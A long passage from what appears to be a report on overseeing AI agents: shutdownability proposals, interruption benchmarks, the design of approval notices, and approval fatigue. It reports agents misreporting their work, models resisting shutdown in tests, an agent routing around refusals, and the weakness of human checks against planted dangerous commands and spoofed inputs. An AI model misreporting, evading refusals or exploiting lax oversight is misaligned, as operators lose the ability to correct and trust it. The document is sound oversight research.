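*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers paying 30 invoices in a four-hour run to paying 29, but has no preference between paying 30 in four hours and paying 60 in eight. If resisting a stop takes the time needed to pay one invoice, an agent that resists pays 29 invoices instead of 30 in a four-hour run, and 59 instead of 60 in an eight-hour run. Resisting is worse at either length, so the agent has no reason to do it.

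Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between the two runs, adding one more invoice to the longer run would make it prefer that run, and it would again have a reason to resist being overridden. Thornley wants the agent to have a gap in its preferences, so that it still prefers neither run after a small improvement to one of them. This avoids the constant rebalancing that utility indifference needs.

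In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) describe a reward meant to train this behaviour. The reward shrinks when the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to new kinds of learning agents and to language models. Their agents that collected coins in small grid worlds learned to vary the length of their runs almost at random, while collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

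Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up too much. In his example, an ordinary agent extends a run from two steps to five so it can collect both coins on the grid. A neutral agent does this only about half the time, even if the longer run would yield a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem. For an accounts-payable agent the loss may be small, because the operator or the calendar normally determines how long it runs. The loss would be larger for an agent that has to keep itself running, for example by renewing its own login during a long job.

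*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) examines what form an agent's goal has to take. It considers agents that maximise a single running total of reward, in settings where an agent earns nothing after it is switched off and can rewrite its own reward to a large fixed value. No single reward of this kind satisfies all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every such setting. The result doesn't rule out good behaviour in one particular office, but it gives reason not to expect a single score to balance payments against obedience everywhere.

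One alternative is to rank obedience above payments, so that no number of invoices paid on time could make up for ignoring an order to stop. Mathematicians call values of this kind non-Archimedean, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for them. It treats shutdown as part of a wider game in which an agent assists a human, and requires that blocking a shutdown the human wants is never the agent's best choice. But Soares and colleagues warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

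A more radical idea is to make being shut down the agent's goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that this would work as a tripwire, since an agent that escaped its controls would then switch itself off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) suggests a version with an inner and an outer sandbox, where breaking out of the inner one lets the agent press its own off button. Its informal proof depends on strong assumptions, including that the agent's abilities don't jump suddenly and that people don't press ahead after a shutdown. The idea looks better suited to testing powerful models than to office work, where an accounts-payable agent with this goal could make bad payments to get the clerk to switch it off.

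### How agents handle changed instructions

Researchers have seen leading models act against a shutdown in some artificial tests, though Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to predict what agents would do when much more is at stake. The evidence is better on redirecting an agent, a milder form of override.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. They used a language model to split each task into an opening request and a later message that adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail. They checked the results by hand. The later message arrives after about 60% as many actions as the agent took when given only the opening request. They tested six models from 2025: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and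 versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The main result is the share of tasks each agent completed within a given number of actions after the message. This share rose quickly for about ten actions and then flattened. When the message added a requirement, Opus completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30. Sonnet went from roughly 40% to 44%, and Haiku from 33% to 38%. The other three agents levelled off between 23% and 30%. When the message corrected a mistake, most agents almost always failed without it, while Opus completed more than 50% of tasks within about 15 actions of receiving it.

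The comparison runs received only the opening request, so the curves can't separate trouble with the interruption from trouble with the task itself. An agent might have failed many of these tasks even with full instructions from the start, so the scores don't show that Opus mishandles 45% of interruptions. When the interruption added requirements, each model had only one to five tasks out of 165 that it completed without the message but failed with it.

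Zou and colleagues also sent up to three messages during a task, each containing information the task needed. Unsurprisingly, Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three. Mistral reached only 14%. DeepSeek did slightly worse with three messages than with two, possibly because the third interfered with information it had already used.

In one failed run, a user gave an agent a new starting point while it was comparing walking and driving times. The old starting point stayed in the map's "From" field, and the agent reported the times for the old route. The accounts-payable agent could fail the same way by replying that it will use the corrected account number and then submitting a form that still contains the old one. The operator should therefore pause the agent before correcting it, and the harness should show her the form's contents before the agent resumes.

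InterruptBench tests how agents handle revised instructions. None of its messages tells the agent to stop, and the agent always has a task to finish afterwards, so a high or low score doesn't show whether an agent would stop when ordered to.

### When the agent pauses to ask

An agent can also hand a decision back to the operator before she notices a problem. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

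| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

The increase with complexity is encouraging, because an agent with a reasonable sense of its own uncertainty should ask more about harder work. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. But only the last row resembles deferring to the human in the off-switch game. An agent that asks for a missing password, for example, has stopped because it can't continue.

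Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. The fact that Claude stops more often than people interrupt it doesn't show that its questions are useful, since an agent that constantly asked about trivial matters would do the same. A better measure would be the share of an agent's serious mistakes that it asked about beforehand. An agent that asked about 10% of its actions at random would ask about roughly 10% of its serious mistakes, so a share of 60% would show that it was choosing its questions well.

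The figures also don't measure whether Claude Code stops when told to, because asking a question is different from accepting an unwelcome answer. An agent that asks only when it is uncertain will miss the errors it makes when it is confident.

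## Telling the operator how to override

The harness has to tell the operator about higher-tier actions even when the agent is confident and raises no question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that people don't always recognise a risky moment. A notice can point it out, and should also give the operator a way to act.

### The permanent control and the notice

The operator needs a permanent control, such as a stop button that is always in the same corner of the screen. She can press it without reading anything, and it works on problems that nobody predicted. She also needs a control for each higher-tier action. This control appears in a notice before the action and expires when the deadline passes.

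Suppose the agent proposes to change one supplier's bank details. The stop button would prevent the change but also halt the rest of the day's work. A button in the notice lets the operator refuse the change while everything else continues. If the agent instead starts sending every supplier the same wrong message, no single notice describes the problem, and the operator needs the stop button.

Magentic-UI is an experimental Microsoft Research interface for agents that use a web browser. The user can take over the browser at any time, and the agent must wait for approval before it does anything irreversible (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026).

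The button in the notice should look different from the stop button. Otherwise, the clerk may believe she has halted the agent when she has refused only one change. If the stop button appears only inside notices, it disappears when she closes them.

A notice can also fail to arrive, which matters most with a veto window. The window should therefore start when the operator's screen confirms that it has displayed the notice, not when the harness sends it. If no confirmation comes, the harness should hold the action and notify a second person.

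### What the notice must contain

A notice about a higher-tier action needs six things:

- the action's effect in plain words, with names and amounts
- what nobody will be able to undo afterwards
- the control that blocks or changes this action
- the deadline for using it
- what happens if the operator doesn't answer
- whom to call if she is unsure or too late

Most of these also appear in published design advice. In his guide *Designing For Agentic AI*, the user-experience researcher Yocco recommends replacing a technical command such as "cancel_booking" with a sentence that names the flight. He calls the preview of an action "a decision point, not just a notification" and lets the user proceed, edit the plan or take over the task. Offering more than acceptance or rejection seems worthwhile, because four of the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to propose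 an alternative when Magentic-UI asked them to accept or reject an action.

Yocco also recommends showing how long an undo remains available, with the example "Undo available for 15 minutes". A clock time, such as "Undo available until 10:00 a.m.", is safer because a clerk who reads the message later can't tell when the 15 minutes began.

### Two notices for the same change

At 1:52 p.m. on Tuesday, an email asks the company to pay Harlow Packaging, an invented supplier, into a new bank account. The agent proposes the change at 2:10. The next payment to Harlow, for $60,000, is due at 10:00 on Wednesday morning. A poor notice might look like this:

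> Supplier record update
>
> I'm updating Harlow Packaging's record at the supplier's request, so that its payment information stays current. This is a routine change. Confidence: 96%.
>
> Buttons: OK / Dismiss

A good one takes less than a minute to read:

> **Change Harlow Packaging's bank account?**  
> Current account: ending 208, used for 31 payments since 2023.  
> Proposed account: ending 731, never used.  
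> Source: an email at 1:52 p.m. today. Nobody has confirmed it by phone.  
> If you approve, every later payment will go to the new account, starting with $60,000 at 10:00 a.m. Wednesday. You can restore the old account until then. After that, recovering the $60,000 depends on the bank and the recipient.  
> If you don't answer by 10:00 a.m. Wednesday, the old account stays on file and the $60,000 stays on hold.  
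> Before you approve, call Harlow on the number in the supplier file, not the number in the email.  
> Buttons: Keep the old account / Approve the change / Approve, but hold the $60,000  
> If you're unsure or too late, the payments desk is on extension 214.

| Poor notice | Good notice | What the difference does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Supplier record update" | The title mentions the bank account | The clerk can tell this change from a corrected postal address |
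| No account numbers | Both accounts, with their history | She sees that the money would go somewhere it has never gone |
| "At the supplier's request" | An email that nobody has confirmed | She learns that the sender's identity is an assumption |
| "A routine change" | $60,000 on Wednesday, and every later payment | She can judge how much checking the change deserves |
| "Confidence: 96%" | Instructions for a phone call | She gets a way to check the change instead of a reason to skip the check |
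| "OK" and "Dismiss" | Buttons that name the result | She doesn't have to guess whether "Dismiss" refuses the change or only closes the box |
| No deadline | 10:00 a.m. Wednesday | She can finish other work first without losing the chance to undo |
| Nothing about silence | The old account stays and the payment waits | She has no reason to approve in a hurry before leaving her desk |
| No contact | An extension number | She can reach someone who is able to call the bank |

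This much explanation suits a change of bank details. A $400 payment needs only a line or two, because operators who had to read long notices about small actions would have less attention left for the large ones.

### Writing the notice from the tool call

The poor notice is text from the agent. If a false email has misled the agent, its description of the change will be misleading as well. The harness can avoid this because it receives the actual tool call before anything happens. For Harlow, the call might contain a supplier number and the new account number. Fixed code then does the rest:

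1. It looks up the supplier's name, current account and payment history in the company's database.
2. It searches the payment queue for payments that would go to the new account.
3. It fills in a template that someone wrote in advance for changes of bank details.
4. After approval, it passes on the call only if every value matches what the clerk saw.

The line about the phone call should come from a record that only staff can edit, and it should read "nobody has confirmed" until a person logs a call. The agent's explanation can still help, for example by identifying the email behind the request, but the harness should show it separately, label it as unchecked and link to the original email.

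Users often report that an agent's account of its work is wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a model to find 6,623 descriptions of an agent carrying out a task in a way its user did not expect. In 10.3% of these, the agent had misreported its own actions. One agent said it had updated all 15 files, but its user found one unchanged. People post about unusual and frustrating experiences, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents misreport.

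A detailed log doesn't remove the problem if the agent writes the log itself. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant used Magentic-UI to order food. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested a related method for long coding tasks. Their software uses fixed rules to group an agent's messages, tool calls and results, and links each item to its source. A monitoring model then reads the groups and picks out decisions that the user should verify. One test used real sessions in which the user later objected to something, and the monitor saw only what came before the objection. Across eight models, monitors usually found such decisions and the evidence for them better with the grouped record than with the raw one.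 The study measured how well models found the evidence, but its only material on how people used the results was five illustrative cases.

The tool call shows what will change but not whether the email was genuine. It may also omit side effects, so the person who adds a tool has to list everything it does. Zhu and Cai point out that a structured call names the operation and its values, while an agent that works through screens sends mouse and keyboard commands. A notice reading "click at 412, 630" would be useless, so the harness has to read the completed form before such an agent submits it.

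Attackers can also put text into the values themselves, for example by naming a new supplier "Harlow Packaging (verified)". The harness should take names from existing records where possible and mark any outside text as a quotation.

### Asking before it is too late

A notice lets the operator override an action only if it arrives while she can still prevent the effect. Zhu and Cai warn that approval prompts can come after the meaningful decision has been made. A prompt that arrives after the action only notifies her, even if it has a "No" button.

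| When the notice arrives | What the clerk can still do |
| --- | --- |
| 2:10 p.m. Tuesday, before the change | Call Harlow, then approve or refuse, with the payment on time |
| 9:55 a.m. Wednesday, before the change | Refuse, approve without a call, or pay late |
| 9:58 a.m. Wednesday, after the change | Restore the old account, if she reads the notice within two minutes |
| 10:05 a.m. Wednesday, after the payment | Ask the bank to cancel |

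Only the first notice gives her time to check whether the request is genuine. If she takes five minutes on average to respond, as assumed earlier, she has a 95% chance of seeing the notice within 15 minutes. If a call to the supplier takes another 20 minutes, the notice must arrive by 9:25, assuming she is at her desk and someone at Harlow answers. An agent that receives a request on Tuesday should therefore ask that day.

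The decision can also become hard to reverse before the agent makes the important tool call. If the agent emails Harlow at 2:05 to confirm the new account and asks the clerk for approval at 2:10, the clerk can't refuse without breaking a promise to the supplier or alerting a thief. The agent should ask the clerk before it sends the confirmation.

Agents can also ask too often, but the Reddit users complained more about agents that didn't ask. Using a model, Mittal and colleagues found 276 descriptions of agents taking consequential actions without permission and 81 of agents asking when they should have gone ahead. The same caution about who posts applies here, and people are probably less likely to post about an unnecessary question than about a deleted database.

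### What people miss when they oversee agents

A notice matters more if people tend to miss serious problems without one. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate short written scenarios. The kinds of failure they rated as more severe tended to be the ones they rated as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and the ratings are opinions about scenarios rather than measurements of what people notice.

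Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, observed people more directly. They built 16 tasks on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example by ticking a consent box in advance. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent on the other eight. When overseeing, participants watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause, and skipped ahead to signal disagreement. On the task with harmful default settings, participants avoided those settings 33% of the time alone and 80% when overseeing the agent.

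The results are less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the paper's figures show 10 improvements, four ties and two declines. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person can move a result by about nine percentage points. The comparison with people working alone also can't separate the benefit of oversight from the effect of the agent avoiding some traps without it.

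How participants avoided the traps matters more for the design of notices. They often ended a task without identifying the trap, because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms. They also focused on whatever the agent had selected. One said they "did not even see other ones" after the agent clicked on a product. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

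Participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. This is encouraging, but the study did not test the agent without these requests, and participants were not spending their own money. Their narrow attention is a reason to show the old account number beside the new one. A notice with only the new number would keep the clerk's attention on the agent's choice.

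In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether people know when they have checked enough. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks the researchers supplied. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions and that they could run their own tests.

They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, while their average confidence went from 4.17 to 4.09. Detection varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Operators' confidence in their own checking is therefore a poor guide to whether they have checked properly.

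Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory step in 65 of the 71 cases, so lack of effort doesn't explain most of the misses. But in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero, but a general request to "check" the code might not have.

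A notice that says "Please review carefully" is therefore unlikely to help much. A better notice names the check most likely to expose a serious error, such as calling the number on file to confirm a change of bank details. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test such a notice, but the recommendation follows from where their participants went wrong.

The study also suggests that a warning wears off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the result favours a notice at the moment of the action over a general reminder in the morning.

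### When more explanation makes people overconfident

Explaining more could help people who miss problems because they lack information, but an explanation can also make a wrong action look well considered. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found evidence of this risk in their second and third studies, each with 12 participants, all from a large technology company, who judged the results of completed tasks.

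The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People identified 9 of 23 wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a text summary linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so this is weak evidence for the ranking. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked reasonable.

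The third study tested an improved version of the list of requirements and assumptions against the ordinary display.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The time saving may be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the other. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct results. With the new display, they were also more confident in their judgments when they missed an error, although that estimate is imprecise too.

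The design of the display may explain some of this. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record described as complete, even if the record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have raised confidence. A notice drawn from the company's database would not repeat errors in the agent's record, but it could still create false confidence. The clerk might read "31 payments since 2023" and feel that she had checked the new account, when she had only learned the history of the old one.

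The objection is a good reason to be selective. A notice should include facts that could change the operator's decision and leave out general reassurance. It should also state what nobody has checked. Participants in the second study valued this information, and one ranked the list of requirements first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find.

Yocco recommends displaying a confidence score so that users look harder at doubtful plans, but they may also check the other plans less carefully. If an agent treats a fraudulent email as genuine, its score will probably be high, exactly when the clerk needs to be suspicious. Yocco also suggests aiming for users to accept more than 85% of plans without edits. This target has a similar flaw, because someone who approves everything unread would meet it. A more useful measure he proposes is whether people can list a plan's steps ten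 seconds after the preview disappears.

For the riskiest changes, the harness could require the result of the check before it enables the approval button. The clerk would enter the name of the person at Harlow who confirmed the new account. Although she could invent a name, having to enter one would keep her from approving the change by reflex.

### Notices that change their appearance

Even a well-written notice becomes familiar. Computer-security researchers have tried to slow this by changing a warning's appearance, such as its colours or layout, each time a person sees it. In brain scans that Bonnie Anderson and colleagues reported in 2015, activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, but dropped less when the warning's appearance varied.

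Anthony Vance and colleagues followed people for longer in experiments published in 2018. Over five days of brain scans and eye tracking, people's attention to warnings declined, though it partly recovered overnight. Varying the warnings' appearance reduced the decline. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installing phone apps saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the standard warnings less as the weeks passed. When the warnings' appearance varied, the decline was slower, and most people still heeded them at the end.

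This is better evidence about behaviour over time than any of the agent studies provide, but it comes from a different task. A clerk who sees ten tier-4 notices a day will see 150 in three weeks and more than 2,000 in a year, so she may get used to the new designs too. Variation can also slow her down if she has to search for a button with two minutes left. The harness could vary the heading or border while keeping the deadline and buttons in fixed positions, and it should never change the permanent stop button.

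It may work better to vary the notices through their content. One could open with "This account has never received a payment" and another with "This is four times the supplier's usual amount", so that they look different for a reason that matters to the decision. This idea, like several others here, still needs testing with people who oversee agents.

| Element | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Asking for confirmation before a consequential action | Tang and colleagues saw people examine these requests, but had no comparison without them |
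| Requirements and assumptions linked to evidence | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested them on completed tasks, with no more errors caught and higher confidence in missed ones |
| Plain words, a third choice, an undo deadline and a human contact | Yocco recommends them without test data |
| A preview of the whole task, and screenshots or replays afterwards | Mittal and colleagues recommend them but did not test them |
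| Evidence taken from tool calls and their results | Sun and colleagues tested it mainly with models as monitors |
| Naming a specific check, and stating what happens on silence | Inferences from how people and veto windows fail |
| Changing the appearance | Tested with security warnings, not with notices about agents |

A company doesn't need a trial before it adds a deadline or a phone number, because the operator can't override the agent without them. Check marks, confidence scores and long explanations can make her check less, so the company should test those on its own operators before adding them.

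## How people respond to frequent prompts

Even a well-written notice fails if the operator approves the request without reading it. Programmers encountered this problem first because a coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in a session, nearly always for something harmless.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of how people respond to a harmful request. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

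The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
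| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the reviewer model wrongly allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, perhaps because the commands the model missed also looked less alarming to a person. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

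Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The drop may be due to waning attention, or to differences between the testers who met the command early and those who met it late, since each tester saw only one planted command and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared. For example, careful testers might refuse 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones 5%, no matter how many prompts they have seen. If 60% of the testers who meet the command early are careful, the early rate is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%. If only hasty testers click through 50 prompts before they meet it, the late rate is 5%, even though nobody became less careful.

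Even if the drop is real, it explains little of the total failure, because testers would still have approved 83% of the dangerous commands if they had all kept to the early rate. The causes of this early failure probably include habits from earlier work, trouble reading commands, and little reason to protect a computer that wasn't theirs.

With this many testers, sampling error is small (the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 16%). The doubts are about the setting. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in the post announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default, so a poor human score was in its interest. People may look harder when their own customer database is at risk. But the testers may also have looked harder than usual if they knew that someone was evaluating them, which would make 13.6% too high.

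### When harmful requests are common

People do much better in studies where many of the requests are bad. In Yan's simulated day, people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, or 68% excluding the harmless phone call to the airport.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has said that an outside auditor may receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file it had built from raw invoice rows. One group saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the next step. Another saw the user's original restriction, the file's history and a sentence stating the combined effect.

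| Study | Requests per person | Share that deserved refusal | Bad requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Varied, sometimes more than 50 | One planted per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 18 | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect stated | 12 | 50% | 75.8% |

Rarity probably explains part of the gap. In a visual search experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when they were present half the time, but 30% when they were present 1% of the time. The agent studies also differ in their participants, tasks and definitions of harm, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from rarity.

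Fatigue can't explain why people using Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, since a session had only 12 requests. The prompt left out the restriction and the file's history, so reading it more carefully would have revealed little. People who saw the combined effect took a median of 33 seconds per decision, against 16 with the conventional prompt, and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests (86% against 92%). The groups had only 20 people each, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Still, the result separates bad approvals caused by fatigue, which call for fewer prompts, from those caused by missing information, which call for more informative prompts.

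### What an approval rate can show

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and linked it to approval fatigue. Most of the actions are safe, and a careful person would approve those too, so the high rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading the prompts.

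An operator's approval rate doesn't show how well they catch dangerous prompts. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts ask for something dangerous, an operator who reads everything might refuse all 10, plus 20 harmless requests because she wants the work done differently. Another who refuses 30 prompts at random would catch only 0.3 of the dangerous ones on average, yet both approve 97%. Telling them apart requires knowing which prompts deserved refusal, and the experiment with planted commands provides this for one prompt per tester. After 50 prompts, the testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands, barely above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse. The two groups aren't the same, but the similar rates suggest that a command's danger had little influence on the testers' decisions by then.

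Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But a plan contains many choices, and people may reject a plan just to ask for changes, so a gap between 3% and 39% would appear even if everyone read every prompt.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began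 with the checks off.

The 97% figure leaves out prompts that never appeared because users had switched them off. Switching prompts off can be reasonable if the agent runs in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, but the settings data don't separate those sessions from ones in which the agent could reach a live system.

### Tired of prompts, or watching instead?

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

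Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. Another possible explanation is that people get tired of the prompts and turn them off. The best evidence for Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users interrupt more, because people who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to do so.

However, interruptions can rise even as supervision falls. Users who see prompts can object by refusing one or by interrupting, while users who have turned prompts off can only interrupt. Suppose a new user sees five prompts in each of 100 turns, refuses 3% of them and interrupts five times. That user objects 20 times, 15 of them by refusing a prompt. An experienced user who sees no prompts and interrupts nine times in 100 turns interrupts nearly twice as often but objects less than half as often.

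People interrupt for various reasons. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and in the largest group (32%), people supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 14%, people had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. None of these groups isolates the interruptions that matter most for safety, those that stop a harmful action in time.

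Anthropic offers other explanations for the trend: experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the product's defaults at the time required newcomers to approve each action. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent needed less correction or that people checked its work less often.

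| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97% of prompts approved | People rarely refuse an action | Whether they refuse the dangerous ones |
| 39% of plans rejected | People will say no to a proposal | How many actions also deserved a no |
| 25% of sessions begin with checks off | Many sessions have no prompts to read | Whether the agent could reach anything valuable |
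| Auto-approval rises from 20% to over 40% | Experienced users rely less on prompts | Whether they watch instead |
| Interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns | Experienced users still step in | Whether they do so before harm occurs |
| 13.6% of planted commands refused | Prompts alone can be a weak check | How people act when their own systems are at risk |

The two readings could each be true of different people. A direct test would plant a harmful action in sessions where experienced users had turned the prompts off, then count how often they stopped it before it took effect. Even a good result might not apply to agents that pay invoices. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. A clerk who interrupts an accounts-payable agent a minute after it makes a payment is too late to prevent that payment.

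### How developers decide when to look

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. Some look at only one part of a request, such as the named file (32%) or the command or title (25%).

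People check a request more closely mostly when it looks risky. About 77% do so when the request is to write, delete or gain wider system privileges, and 64% when it is unexpected. These are sensible rules, but they work only if a harmful action looks risky. A change of bank details titled "Supplier record update" would not get a closer check for either reason.

How carefully people review a prompt also depends on things unrelated to the action. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of using an agent, and another described skipping review altogether with a delivery due in three hours. After a different interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals.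 Operators have less reason to read the next prompt if their refusals seem to make no difference.

These are self-reports, and they probably overstate how careful people are. About 70% of the respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The comparison is imperfect because the groups differ and a person can read a command attentively without recognising the danger.

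The 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents at work. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Some found correcting an agent midway unreliable, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. They discussed reviewing the results afterwards more than any other part of supervision, and they took shortcuts in these reviews, treating passing tests as proof that the code was right and skimming summaries for anything odd.

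The developers checked the agent's work more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. But they also tended to trust the agent more where they knew less. One said they usually had to trust the model on technical details of an unfamiliar library. Safety requires the opposite, because operators who know little about a subject are the least able to notice a mistake.

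These interviews count against the idea that experienced users generally watch their agents, although the developers mostly delegated small tasks. Salerno and colleagues' survey, a year later, gives the idea more support. In it, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, but 40% also said they let it run with little active monitoring. Both answers can be true if people step in when they happen to notice something. Stepping in this way is useful, but it is much weaker than supervision that can catch errors that aren't obvious.

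### Drug alerts in hospitals

Medical researchers have studied frequent warnings for far longer and with much larger samples. Prescribing software warns a doctor when a drug may interact with another or when the patient may be allergic to it. Researchers call it an "override" when the doctor dismisses the alert and prescribes the drug anyway. This kind of override corresponds to approving an agent's action, not to stopping it.

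Saul Weingart and colleagues found in 2003 that primary-care doctors overrode 89% of high-severity drug-interaction alerts. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reported override rates between 49% and 96% for drug-safety alerts in general. As with permission prompts, a high override rate could mean that the doctors are careless or that the alerts are useless.

Karen Nanji and colleagues addressed that question in a 2014 study of about 157,000 alerts to doctors treating outpatients. The doctors overrode 53% of them. Reviewers judged a sample of the overrides and found about half appropriate, but the share ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies. A similar review of approved permission prompts, sorted by type of action, would be far better evidence about carelessness than the 97% figure.

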